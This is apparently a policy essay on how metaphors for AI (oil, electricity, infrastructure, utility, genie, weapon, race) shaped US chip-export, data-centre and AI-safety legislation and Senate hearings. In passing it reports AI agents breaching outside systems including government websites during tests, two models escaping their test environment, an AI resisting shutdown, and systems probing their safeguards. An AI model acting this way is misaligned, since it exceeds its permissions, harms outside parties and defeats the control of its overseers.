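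The oil metaphor leaves out the drivers whose phones supply the data. It treats their phones as the oil field, the company as the driller and the finished model as the petrol. Nobody asks what happened to oil before it was drilled, so the history of the data before collection seems irrelevant, and Maas notes that this drops questions about misappropriation and exploitation. The sunlight metaphor also weakens the drivers' position. Nobody has a private claim on sunshine, so a driver who wants to keep clinic visits out of the common pool of data has little basis for objecting.

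Oil is also a poor guide to how data works. Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, but the app company, a rival and the city's planners can all train models on the same records. The records are scarce only if the company keeps them secret or the law stops others from copying them. Maas also cites criticism that the metaphor skews comparisons of countries' military AI. Counting data like barrels of oil would put the country with the most data ahead, even though a billion shopping records won't help a drone recognise a tank.

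The labour metaphor could end up helping large companies, even though it seems the most hostile to them in the table and oil the friendliest. If the law made developers pay every driver, perhaps only the richest developers could afford to train the model. Opening the records to all might also benefit the firms with the most chips more than anyone else. EU privacy law avoids the choice among these metaphors because it treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, which a driver has without owning anything.

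### Chips: a resource to withhold or to sell

By 2025, American officials were describing computing power, or "compute", in the language of natural resources. The Trump administration called advanced compute "essential to the AI era" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and described "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" as a matter of national security. American Compass, a conservative think tank, later quoted those lines as the administration's stated policy.

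Chips fit the comparison better than data does. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and customs officers can stop a shipment of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Explaining the reasoning behind export controls to the Senate, Feith (2026) said that talent, capital, energy and data would all help decide the competition with China, but that compute was likely to be the decisive factor and that the United States and its allies had a substantial advantage in it.

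The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and related equipment to China in October 2022, but the controls did not stop all shipments. CSIS cites estimates that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets, and allegations that the Chinese firm Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC.

Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to tighten the controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Representative Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let companies export chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H20 to countries such as China without a licence, unless the government had blacklisted the buyer. More powerful chips would need a licence and congressional approval, according to Tom's Hardware's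 *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would give American firms a "right of first refusal" on chips before a manufacturer could sell them to China. Neither Banks's bill nor Mast's had become law by late June 2026.

Ball (2025) told a House hearing that such measures missed something more important than chips, "the machines that make the machines". If chips are oil, these machines are the drilling rigs, and the United States was still letting China buy much of the equipment it needed to build its own chip industry.

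The oil metaphor can also justify selling chips. Countries with oil usually sell it, sometimes to rivals, and take a royalty. In 2025 the Trump administration first banned sales of even a weaker Nvidia chip to China, then changed course, and in December announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, with exporters paying the government a 25% fee. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own. An oil exporter that wants to keep a customer dependent reasons in much the same way.

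The same administration described compute as a resource to deny to adversaries and, within months, agreed to sell it to the chief adversary for a fee. The metaphor directed attention to who held the chips, and both policies addressed that issue. The choice between them depended on facts such as how soon Huawei could make a good substitute and how much the H200 would help Chinese developers. Commercial interests also favoured Sacks's position, since American chipmakers would recover lost sales.

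Supporters of tighter controls have often preferred a comparison with weapons. At an event in Washington, Banks argued that a country at war does not hand the other side its "best weapons and technologies", according to remarks published by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). A 25% fee that seems normal for oil would seem absurd for missiles, so a legislator who wants to prevent the sale at any price has good reason to talk about weapons. The argument continued in September 2026, when Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the subject during his meeting with President Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

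Export controls address one form of misuse, the use of American chips by a hostile army. Mast said he would "jump to the conclusion" that chips sold to Chinese companies would also serve the military. By the logic of the controls, concentrating compute in the United States and allied countries is a success, so even a dangerous model trained in Texas counts as an American gain. That logic ignores misalignment, but the controls could still help against it. A government that wanted to limit the training of very capable models would need to know where the chips were, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would help with that, whether or not Cotton intended it.

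### The new electricity

Andrew Ng, who compared AI to an electric motor in the debate over SB 1047, had earlier popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity". The slogan's point is that electricity does most of its good through widespread use. A bakery, for example, gains from electric ovens without owning a power station. Maas notes that such comparisons emphasise AI's use across many sectors and its effects on inequality and on the value of capital relative to labour.

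The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the idea more rigorously in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to the summary in the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), Ding shows that countries gain wealth and power mostly by using a new technology throughout their economies, and that being first to develop it matters less. If that is true of AI, the United States could keep its best chips from China and still fall behind a country that used ordinary AI more widely. Legislators would then do better to pay for training and help small firms adopt AI than to restrict chip exports.

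The Internet Governance Project, drawing on another writer, adds three weaknesses of export controls: sorting countries into tiers offends allies, China responds by building its own industry, and better software can reduce the need for chips. It also argues that progress in AI is only incremental, with no finish line, which is a poor description of 2026. Ding doesn't rely on that claim, but does assume that AI will remain a tool that people use. If AI systems came to do most of the research that improves them, a short lead might grow into a long one, and being first would matter a great deal. The disagreement between the oil view and the electricity view is largely about whether that will happen.

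Both views appeared at a Senate hearing in May 2025, recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, asked for faster "diffusion", meaning the use of AI in every part of the American economy, and said that this depended mainly on teaching people the skills. He applied the same reasoning abroad, saying that the contest with China would go to the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". For chip exports, this advice is nearly the opposite of the oil view. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had together urged the Biden administration not to adopt a rule limiting chip exports to much of the world.

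Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should set standards for AI, and said that "just like with electricity" the purpose would be to move fast. Three of the four witnesses said yes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Michael Intrator, the head of the data-centre company CoreWeave, said standards provide a common vocabulary, which speeds everyone up.

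The history of electricity could also support a more cautious lesson. Early wiring started many fires, and in 1897 insurers, electricians and others agreed on the first National Electrical Code. Within a few decades, inspectors were checking household wiring and state commissions were setting the price of power in much of the country. A senator could conclude that people adopt a dangerous technology more readily once it is safe. In the exchange with Cantwell, however, standards were discussed only as a way to go faster. Altman told the same hearing that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous".

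### Building for AI with public help

At that hearing, Intrator told the senators that the nation leading in AI infrastructure would "set the global economic agenda", and he asked for easier permits, abundant energy and stable policy. His company, CoreWeave, ran more than 30 data centres with over 250,000 specialised chips. Altman had just visited the first site of Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment in data centres, and wanted the country to build much more infrastructure like it.

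"Infrastructure" is partly a literal description, because a data centre is a large building full of machines. It becomes a metaphor when people treat a private company's computers like a highway that the whole nation is waiting for. The builder then looks like a public benefactor and the permit office like an obstacle. In this view, the harm is delay, and everyone suffers from it. This leads to laws that remove procedures and offer public support.

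The Trump administration's AI Action Plan devoted one of its three main parts to infrastructure, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", which echoes an older slogan about drilling for oil. The plan proposed exempting data centres from some environmental reviews and making federal land available for them. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up permits and the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. To qualify, a project generally had to involve at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand, a scale on which very few companies build.

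In the plan, the administration also proposed developing spot and forward markets for compute, like those for commodities, to help smaller users. It observed that a company needing a lot of compute must often sign a long contract with one of the giant cloud providers, which most academics and many startups can't afford. Here, comparing compute with a resource such as oil supported wider access, a goal one would more readily expect from people who describe it as a public utility.

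Public computing programmes are more like building a road. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on powerful computers. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Scott Wiener first proposed in SB 1047. These programmes spread access to AI beyond the companies that can pay for it. But the federal pilot has relied partly on contributions from firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so it helps researchers a good deal without making them less dependent on those firms.

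### Household power bills in September 2026

Congress faced several AI problems at once in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI threatened human existence, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of Congress were alarmed. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

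Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that included loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. No safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police". Republican senators later blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

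On 18 June, Representatives Gabe Evans, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, introduced a measure on electricity bills. According to its title, U.S. Congress' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would amend a 1978 utility law to create a federal standard for recovering the full cost of upgrades that serve very large customers. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the measure as "relatively toothless" and as the only action that Congress could plausibly take before the November elections.

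A new data centre may need power stations, transmission lines and transformers, and a utility can spread their cost over all its customers. Castor (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, objected to families paying for "the energy infrastructure for the wealthiest companies in the world". The proposed standard would instead require a data centre using 100 megawatts or more to pay for everything built to serve it, including any costs still unpaid if the company cancelled the project. It would also have to give financial guarantees before construction began.

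State regulators, however, would only have to consider the standard. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, a regulator would have one year to open the question or set a hearing and two years to decide, and it could reject the standard if it gave its reasons in writing. A utility would be exempt if its state had already adopted a similar rule, held a proceeding on one, or voted on one in the legislature. Saunders, a political scientist, suspects that this exemption covers many of the utilities with the most data centres. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners similarly expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states, as Howland reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026).

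The bill went through committee by 52 votes to 0 on 21 July, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026), and the House passed it on 16 September by 417 to 3. The next day, a single Democrat blocked an attempt to pass it in the Senate without a vote, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). On 30 September, 57 senators voted to take it up and 43 voted against, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected that it was too weak. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted data centres to pay "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Congress enacted neither a safety law nor an electricity law that month, but the electricity bill got much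 further.

The bill's history counts against the idea that talk of AI as electricity or infrastructure drew legislators' attention to power lines and away from runaway software. A data centre uses a lot of electricity, and nobody needs a metaphor to see that it might raise the neighbours' bills. Evans and Castor's original text defined large customers by their peak demand, whatever they did with the power, so the bill might at first have applied to a steelworks and did not depend on any idea of what AI is like. The committee later narrowed the definition to computing facilities, after which the American Iron and Steel Institute and other groups dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

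Voters' interests explain much more. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in late August, 65% of respondents said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Evans and Castor were both in competitive races. Republicans in other close contests pushed their leaders to hold the vote, as Portuondo and Davidson reported in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (2026). The bill's main Senate champion, Jon Husted of Ohio, was defending his seat against an opponent who attacked his past support for data centres. Saunders points out that households can see what they stand to lose without first deciding what they think about superintelligence.

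But voters were also worried about AI's safety. Portuondo and Davidson say concern about both costs and safety had reached "a fever pitch", so public interest alone can't explain why only one of them got a floor vote in the House. The electricity bill required very little of anyone. It extended a procedure that had existed since 1978 and built on Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement without enforcement that more than 200 governors, utilities and developers had joined by July (Worland, 2026, *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI*). Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee, could therefore argue that the bill suited the White House. A Republican who voted for a kill switch would have been defying the president on a matter he had called a hoax.

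The contrast was plainest in Speaker Mike Johnson's position. He thought that companies could regulate themselves on safety, but his *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) presented the vote as making companies, not American families, responsible for electricity costs. Evans told the House that the country had to build data centres to compete with China, but not "on the back of Americans" paying electric bills. The infrastructure metaphor may have had some influence here, by making construction seem necessary and leaving only the question of who should pay. But Evans, as a candidate in a marginal district, had every reason to say the same thing without the metaphor, so his speech isn't good evidence of the metaphor's influence.

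### Utility law for and against the largest firms

Under American utility law, a power company gets a protected territory and the chance to earn a fair return, and in exchange it must serve everyone there at prices that a regulator approves. People who call AI a utility may want either the protections or the obligations, and which they want matters a great deal for concentration of power.

The 2025 executive order offers companies public help and requires little access in return. A firm that gets a quick permit and a federal loan for a 100-megawatt data centre doesn't have to rent any of it to a rival or a university. Ordinary electricity pricing can unintentionally have a similar effect. Spreading the cost of a new power line over all customers is fair when they all benefit, but becomes a subsidy when only one company does. The Ratepayer Protection Act also uses a data-centre size of 100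 megawatts to decide who should pay more. Senator Martin Heinrich's rival bill comes closer to the full bargain, because very large customers would have to finance the grid infrastructure they need and would get reliable transmission service in exchange. Both bills would remove a subsidy without giving anyone else access to the computers.

American law has long required some companies to give competitors access to their facilities. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered a group of railway companies that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to admit competing railways on fair terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose applying this tradition to AI. They argue that a few firms dominate the markets for the chips and cloud computing that AI developers depend on. Their remedies include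 rules against discriminating between customers, limits on owning businesses at several levels of the industry, and publicly run alternatives. The rules against discrimination would, for example, stop a cloud company that also develops models from giving its own models the best chips and making competitors wait.

Banks's chip bill would also create an access duty, though Banks talks about it in terms of war rather than utilities. Its right of first refusal would require chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American buyers before sending them to China. Guaranteed access doesn't spread power very far if the best-placed customers are already dominant. A university or startup could benefit from the bill, but so could the largest cloud companies, which buy the most chips. Microsoft and Amazon backed the proposal in 2025.

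A regulator who sets terms for a utility accepts that one company, or a few, will dominate the market, whereas an antitrust enforcer tries to prevent or undo that dominance. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why legislators should panic when they "could just use existing laws". But enforcing existing laws can be slow, and the outcome uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that a federal judge refused that same September to break up Google's advertising-technology business. The case was not about AI models, but it suggests that splitting up a dominant AI company through the courts would take a long legal fight.

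A duty to serve would also need exceptions. A power company normally can't cut off a paying customer over suspicions about what the customer is making, and that rule protects people from an overbearing monopoly. But an AI company has to be able to refuse a customer who wants help writing malicious software. If a legislature applied the electricity rule to AI unchanged, it would limit the power of the largest developers but also make misuse easier.

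## AI as a force that cannot be stopped: the Senate's oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024

People who compare AI to fires, waves and floods, or to a genie that has left its bottle, describe something that arrives by itself. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, titled a 2023 book about AI and biotechnology *The Coming Wave*. If AI is like a wave or a flood, it has no owner for a legislature to tax, license or break up, as an oil field or a power grid does. A government could still warn people, shelter them and repair the damage, but it would make no sense to ask whether anyone should build AI.

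The genie metaphor is slightly different because somebody in the story opens the bottle, but people who say that the genie is out rarely want to discuss who let it out. They mean that nobody can undo what has happened. That is true when a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because it can't get the copies back, but a company that hasn't yet trained a model can still decide not to.

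### Six hearings and three shared understandings

Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the effects of this kind of talk in the US Senate. The study covers six AI oversight hearings held in 2023 and 2024 by a Judiciary Committee subcommittee that Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired. The first three dealt with general rules for AI, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

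Leach listed the witnesses by employer and by the interest they represented, then coded the testimony statement by statement, mostly in passages of about three lines. Leach grouped the passages into themes and wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that came up, looking in particular for ideas that relied on familiar visions of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest.

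Leach found three such understandings, and argues that industry witnesses put them forward and senators took them up:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that future tools would help to cure cancer and admitted that current ones could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat.
- AI is inevitable, so laws to limit its spread are neither possible nor desirable.
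- American companies build AI that carries American values, a belief Leach calls "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned the senators against China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one.

In Leach's view, these beliefs led senators to neglect present harms, such as scams and discrimination, and made stronger rules look infeasible or un-American. Leach is a critic of the industry and predicts that the technology will never live up to its promoters' claims, a prediction that already looks doubtful after the progress of 2026. Leach also overstates the industry's presence, describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counting ten of sixteen, although the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses. By the appendix's categories, eight belonged only to the technology industry and five more had mixed or past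 ties to it. The others included academics, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

Several quotations also read differently in context. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the official transcripts of the first three hearings as *Oversight of A.I* (2024) for May 2023, *Oversight of A.I* (2024) for July and *Oversight of A.I* (2025) for September. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential, but Durbin immediately added that the danger was profound as well. Leach introduces the hands-off approach with Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place", but Klobuchar was asking for guardrails so that the United States would not leave rule-making to other countries. When Altman asked Congress to spare small companies and open-source researchers, he was explaining which larger systems the government should license "in a very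 intense way". The senators did share the beliefs that Leach describes, but they often called for new law as well.

### Two genies and a gold rush

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated most clearly at the September hearing that AI could not be stopped. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, explaining that researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could easily send software around the world. He added that no nation, and certainly no company, "controls a chokepoint to AI development".

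That second claim mattered to Nvidia because American export controls already limited which chips it could sell in China, and four days earlier Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed using such controls on AI hardware. The claim was also doubtful, given TSMC's dominance in making advanced chips. The genie metaphor may have fit published software, but access to the machines for training the largest models was much easier to restrict.

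Dally also told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality", because people would always decide how much power to give an AI system. He therefore thought that nobody could control the spread of AI but that people could fully control each system. Both could be true, just as people can control their own rifles even if nobody can control the spread of rifles. But a legislator who accepted both claims would see neither a way nor a need to hold back the most capable models. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true", and the escape of two OpenAI models from their test environment in 2026 lends him some support. Dally did accept some regulation, saying that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing where necessary.

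Senator Cory Booker used the same image in May. "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle," he told Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman. "Globally, it's exploding." Leach quotes this as evidence that senators had absorbed the industry's belief in inevitability, and Booker did say that nothing could stop AI moving forward. But he had just pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing about AI. He used the genie remark to lead into a question to Marcus about forming an agency.

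Marcus accepted the image but drew a different conclusion from it. He said there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines that could improve themselves, which in his view did not really exist in 2023. The spread of one kind of AI was therefore no reason to give up on controlling the next.

In July, Blumenthal compared AI development to the Gold Rush. He said a pause was not going to happen because everybody was trying to get to the gold "without very many law enforcers out there" to prevent crimes. In this comparison, developers are prospectors and Congress is the missing sheriff. Unlike waves, prospectors choose to come, and a sheriff can arrest them. Later in the same hearing, Blumenthal asked for "a cop on the AI beat" with real enforcement powers.

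The actual Gold Rush is a poor example of something unstoppable. Hydraulic mining companies in California washed away hillsides with jets of water, and the debris was burying farms downstream. A federal court largely ended the practice in 1884 because of this damage.

### The pause that senators dismissed

The pause that Blumenthal dismissed came from an open letter of March 2023, which asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the May hearing Hawley asked each witness about it. Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause", though he expected developers would sometimes need to stop. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards.

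Blumenthal then warned that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. Booker said "Nobody's pausing" and pointed out that no enforcement body could impose a pause. Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, agreed that one was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems. He would have preferred to hold back the release of unreviewed systems to 100 million people rather than stop research.

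Leach is right that something was missing here, because the senators were asked what Congress should do and answered by predicting what would happen. Booker's objection is particularly odd because Congress can create enforcement bodies, and he had been discussing a new one at the same hearing. Congress could not have bound China, but it could have debated a pause for American companies on its merits.

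Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made nearly the same criticism when he testified at the September hearing. He urged legislators to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable", and argued that when they go straight to guardrails, they never ask whether particular systems should exist at all. Hartzog wanted bans on emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public places, predictive policing and social scoring. The EU restricted all four to some degree in its AI Act the following year, so a legislature can decide against particular kinds of AI without stopping the whole field. Blumenthal took up Hartzog's point that AI is not neutral, but then asked whether a licensing regime would be enough to prevent such harms.

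### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Leach argues that the logic of inevitability had "a direct impact" on how senators saw their role, and that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow AI's development or limit the power of the companies behind it. The transcripts contradict the claim about the two men. In May, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Senator Peter Welch compared this with nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman called it a great analogy.

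Blumenthal then drafted a plan with Hawley. They announced it on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The Office of Senator Blumenthal published the text, a single page with five parts.

The main part would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to make it harder for the industry to capture the regulator.

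The framework would also let victims sue AI companies and make clear that the protection Section 230 gives websites does not cover AI. It called for export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, and tell users when they were dealing with AI. The last part, on consumers and children, would require "safety brakes" for high-risk uses. Blumenthal had used that term in July for ways to shut down a system that was out of control. The framework's examples are much milder. People would be told when AI is making a decision and would have the right to have a person review it.

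A senator who thought government could only adapt to AI would be unlikely to propose licensing, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop a company from building or selling a model. Leach and Hartzog could fairly reply that the plan still assumes development will go ahead. It makes the licence depend on good procedures but doesn't require the regulator to refuse a model it finds too dangerous. It also doesn't mention loss of control, although Blumenthal had opened the July hearing by describing an AI system that resists being turned off.

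Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, but Congress never enacted the framework. Inaction by party leaders is a more obvious explanation than a belief that AI was inevitable. Hawley had complained in July that senators talked a lot about large technology companies while the leaders of both parties brought no meaningful bill to the floor. The two senators kept trying, and in September 2025 they proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, whose results would help the Energy Secretary design a permanent evaluation system, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

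Leach's method could not have shown an effect on legislation. Coding themes shows which ideas people expressed at a hearing, but not what they would have proposed without them. To find that out, one might compare the bills of senators who called AI unstoppable with those of similar senators who did not, or check whether anyone's position changed after hearing the argument. The six hearings support a narrower conclusion, that senators who thought AI inevitable rejected a general pause and still wanted regulation. But a senator could have opposed a pause first, because of competition with China, and then found it convenient to say that a pause was impossible.

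### Irreversibility as a reason to hurry

Images of escape can also support early action. In June 2023 Schumer argued in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* that Congress had to move quickly, partly because misinformation that has already spread to millions of households is like a genie that nobody can easily return to its bottle. He also said that the AI revolution would happen "with us or without us", and concluded that Congress should join in and set rules for it. John Jordan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Metaphor*, a short discussion paper for a university event, reads the speech as a call for active oversight and points to its many verbs of human effort.

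Blumenthal and Marcus both used the metaphor of a horse escaping from a barn. In September Blumenthal warned that if Congress let this horse out, AI would be even harder to contain than social media. Marcus had wanted companies to close the barn doors before the horses left, by finding problems while they had a million or ten million users. The horse and the genie both imply that some mistakes are permanent. That is a reason to act at once before an escape and to adapt after one, so the argument depends less on the image than on what the speaker thinks has already escaped.

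Legislators have also passed some demanding laws in response to fires and floods. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required builders in the City of London to use brick or stone. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch spent decades building dams and storm barriers. Both governments acted on the assumption that fires and storms would keep happening. A legislator who thinks that AI is coming whatever anyone does can still impose strict and expensive duties, such as limits on which computers an AI agent may reach, or better security for hospital networks.

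In his opening statement at the July hearing, Blumenthal argued for enforceable laws while calling AI "an inexorable flow of development". He added, "We can condemn it, we can regret it, but it is real." The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for licences and safety research, and also for countermeasures against rogue AI systems, because "no regulation is going to be perfect". Blumenthal wanted the proposed agency to invest in such countermeasures.

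Fire can also stand for something worth keeping alive. Altman described the startups building on AI models and asked that any new regulation "preserve that fire".

### What a force of nature leaves out

Misuse fits these images best of the three risks. Once a model's weights are public, criminals can copy and alter them, and no law will recover every copy. At the July hearing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps for making biological weapons. If a published model could do that, governments would have to rely largely on defences, much as they do against floods. But Bengio pointed out that very few companies could train the largest models, so governments could still prevent further releases. A legislator who thinks of all AI as a genie out of the bottle will overlook that option.

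Comparing AI to a fire or flood suggests loss of control more readily than comparing it to a tool, but it is a poor guide to misalignment. A capable system with a goal of its own might study its safeguards for weaknesses, which the sea doesn't do to a dike. Old genie stories come closer, because in many of them the genie grants exactly what the master asked for and the master regrets it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a similar story to describe misalignment to the senators, that of King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. When Dally and Booker spoke of the genie, they mentioned only its escape, not the wishes.

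Concentration of power is the easiest of the three risks to miss, because describing AI as a wave leaves out who owns it. Blumenthal attributed the "inexorable flow" to the quantity and speed of chips and the effectiveness of algorithms, but companies decide to buy the chips and pay the people who improve the algorithms. Leach argues that the pursuit of ever larger general-purpose models results from choices by powerful people at a small number of companies, and this argument is strongest when applied to concentration of power. Hawley focused on those companies in July, when he described a dystopia in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves".

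The framework that Hawley wrote with Blumenthal nevertheless set no limits on a company's size or market share. Its licences might have helped the largest developers. Altman had warned in May that a company like OpenAI could handle a regulatory burden that smaller companies could not. Marcus had warned that rules might keep out the little players and change nothing else.

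## AI as a weapon and as a race: from the 2023 Senate hearing to the fight over state laws

Senators who thought nothing could stop AI usually had a rival in mind, most often China. The phrase "AI arms race" combines two comparisons that people use for that rivalry. Comparing AI to a weapon implies that it is dangerous, perhaps in anyone's hands, and governments license weapons, inspect the places that make them and sign treaties to limit them. If AI development is a race, the first to finish gets the prize, and regulation looks like an obstacle. Two legislators who both worry about national security can therefore want opposite laws.

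The weapon comparison draws attention to misuse. If a model could help a terrorist design a pathogen, a legislator would want to know who may have it and how well they guard it. The comparison draws less attention to misalignment. A missile can go off by accident, so legislators have reason to ask about tests and safety catches, but it has no aims that differ from its owner's. The comparison can also make concentration of power look like a form of safety. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons and is meant to keep all others from having them. The equivalent for AI would be a small group of approved companies or governments.

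When legislators see AI as a race, the harm they fear is losing it. They then think of misuse mostly as what the rival would do with a lead. Concentration of power hardly looks like a harm to them, because a race is supposed to have one winner. Politicians usually call that winner "America", although much of the benefit would go to a few companies.

The race comparison hides misalignment almost completely. It implies that whoever finishes first wins, but the first developer of a very capable AI might be unable to control it, in which case nobody would have won. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), the researcher Katja Grace instead compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far bank. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint in case the others do, and one sprinter may break the ice for all of them.

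### The printing press or the atom bomb

According to the transcript of the May 2023 Senate hearing, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely and led to greater liberty, or the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said that nobody in the room knew, and that the answer was partly up to the senators and the public.

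Hawley's question was partly about who would hold power. The printing press gave power to ordinary people, while the atomic bomb gave it to a few governments. Hawley wanted AI to work for American liberty, "not for the power of the few".

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a hopeful comparison, saying AI could be "a printing press moment". But he asked for licensing, which free countries require for nuclear plants and not for printing presses. Senator Lindsey Graham led him to the nuclear comparison, saying that the bomb had put a cloud over humanity but that nuclear power might help with climate change. Graham wanted to be sure that people couldn't simply decide one day, "Let's go build a nuclear power plant." A commission licenses such plants, and Altman readily agreed that AI should have a licensing agency too.

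Christina Montgomery of IBM, who had told the senators that AI "is just a tool", did not want a new agency. She thought licences might suit some systems, but preferred rules for particular uses. The remedies at this hearing matched the comparisons quite well, but that doesn't show whether the comparisons or the remedies came first. Montgomery said IBM had been calling for this kind of "precision regulation" for years.

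Altman also wanted global oversight and cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He thought the United States could set international standards because of its power over the companies that supply the chips AI needs. Gary Marcus also favoured an international agency and mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for shared safety research. Six days later, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA to inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them.

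Several senators doubted the precedent. Dick Durbin discounted the nuclear and CERN examples because "government was involved in that from day one", whereas AI companies had started without it and their products crossed borders freely. Graham warned that no scheme would work unless it dealt with China. Richard Blumenthal said you could think of five regulatory failures for every success, and that this was true of the IAEA, among other agencies.

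Loss of control came up indirectly. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that "a berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, intentionally or not, and to name the reforms they would make. Kennedy was mainly asking about dangerous people, but Altman's list included tests for dangerous capabilities, and his example was whether a model could copy itself and escape. That example went beyond the weapon comparison, because a bomb can't copy itself or escape.

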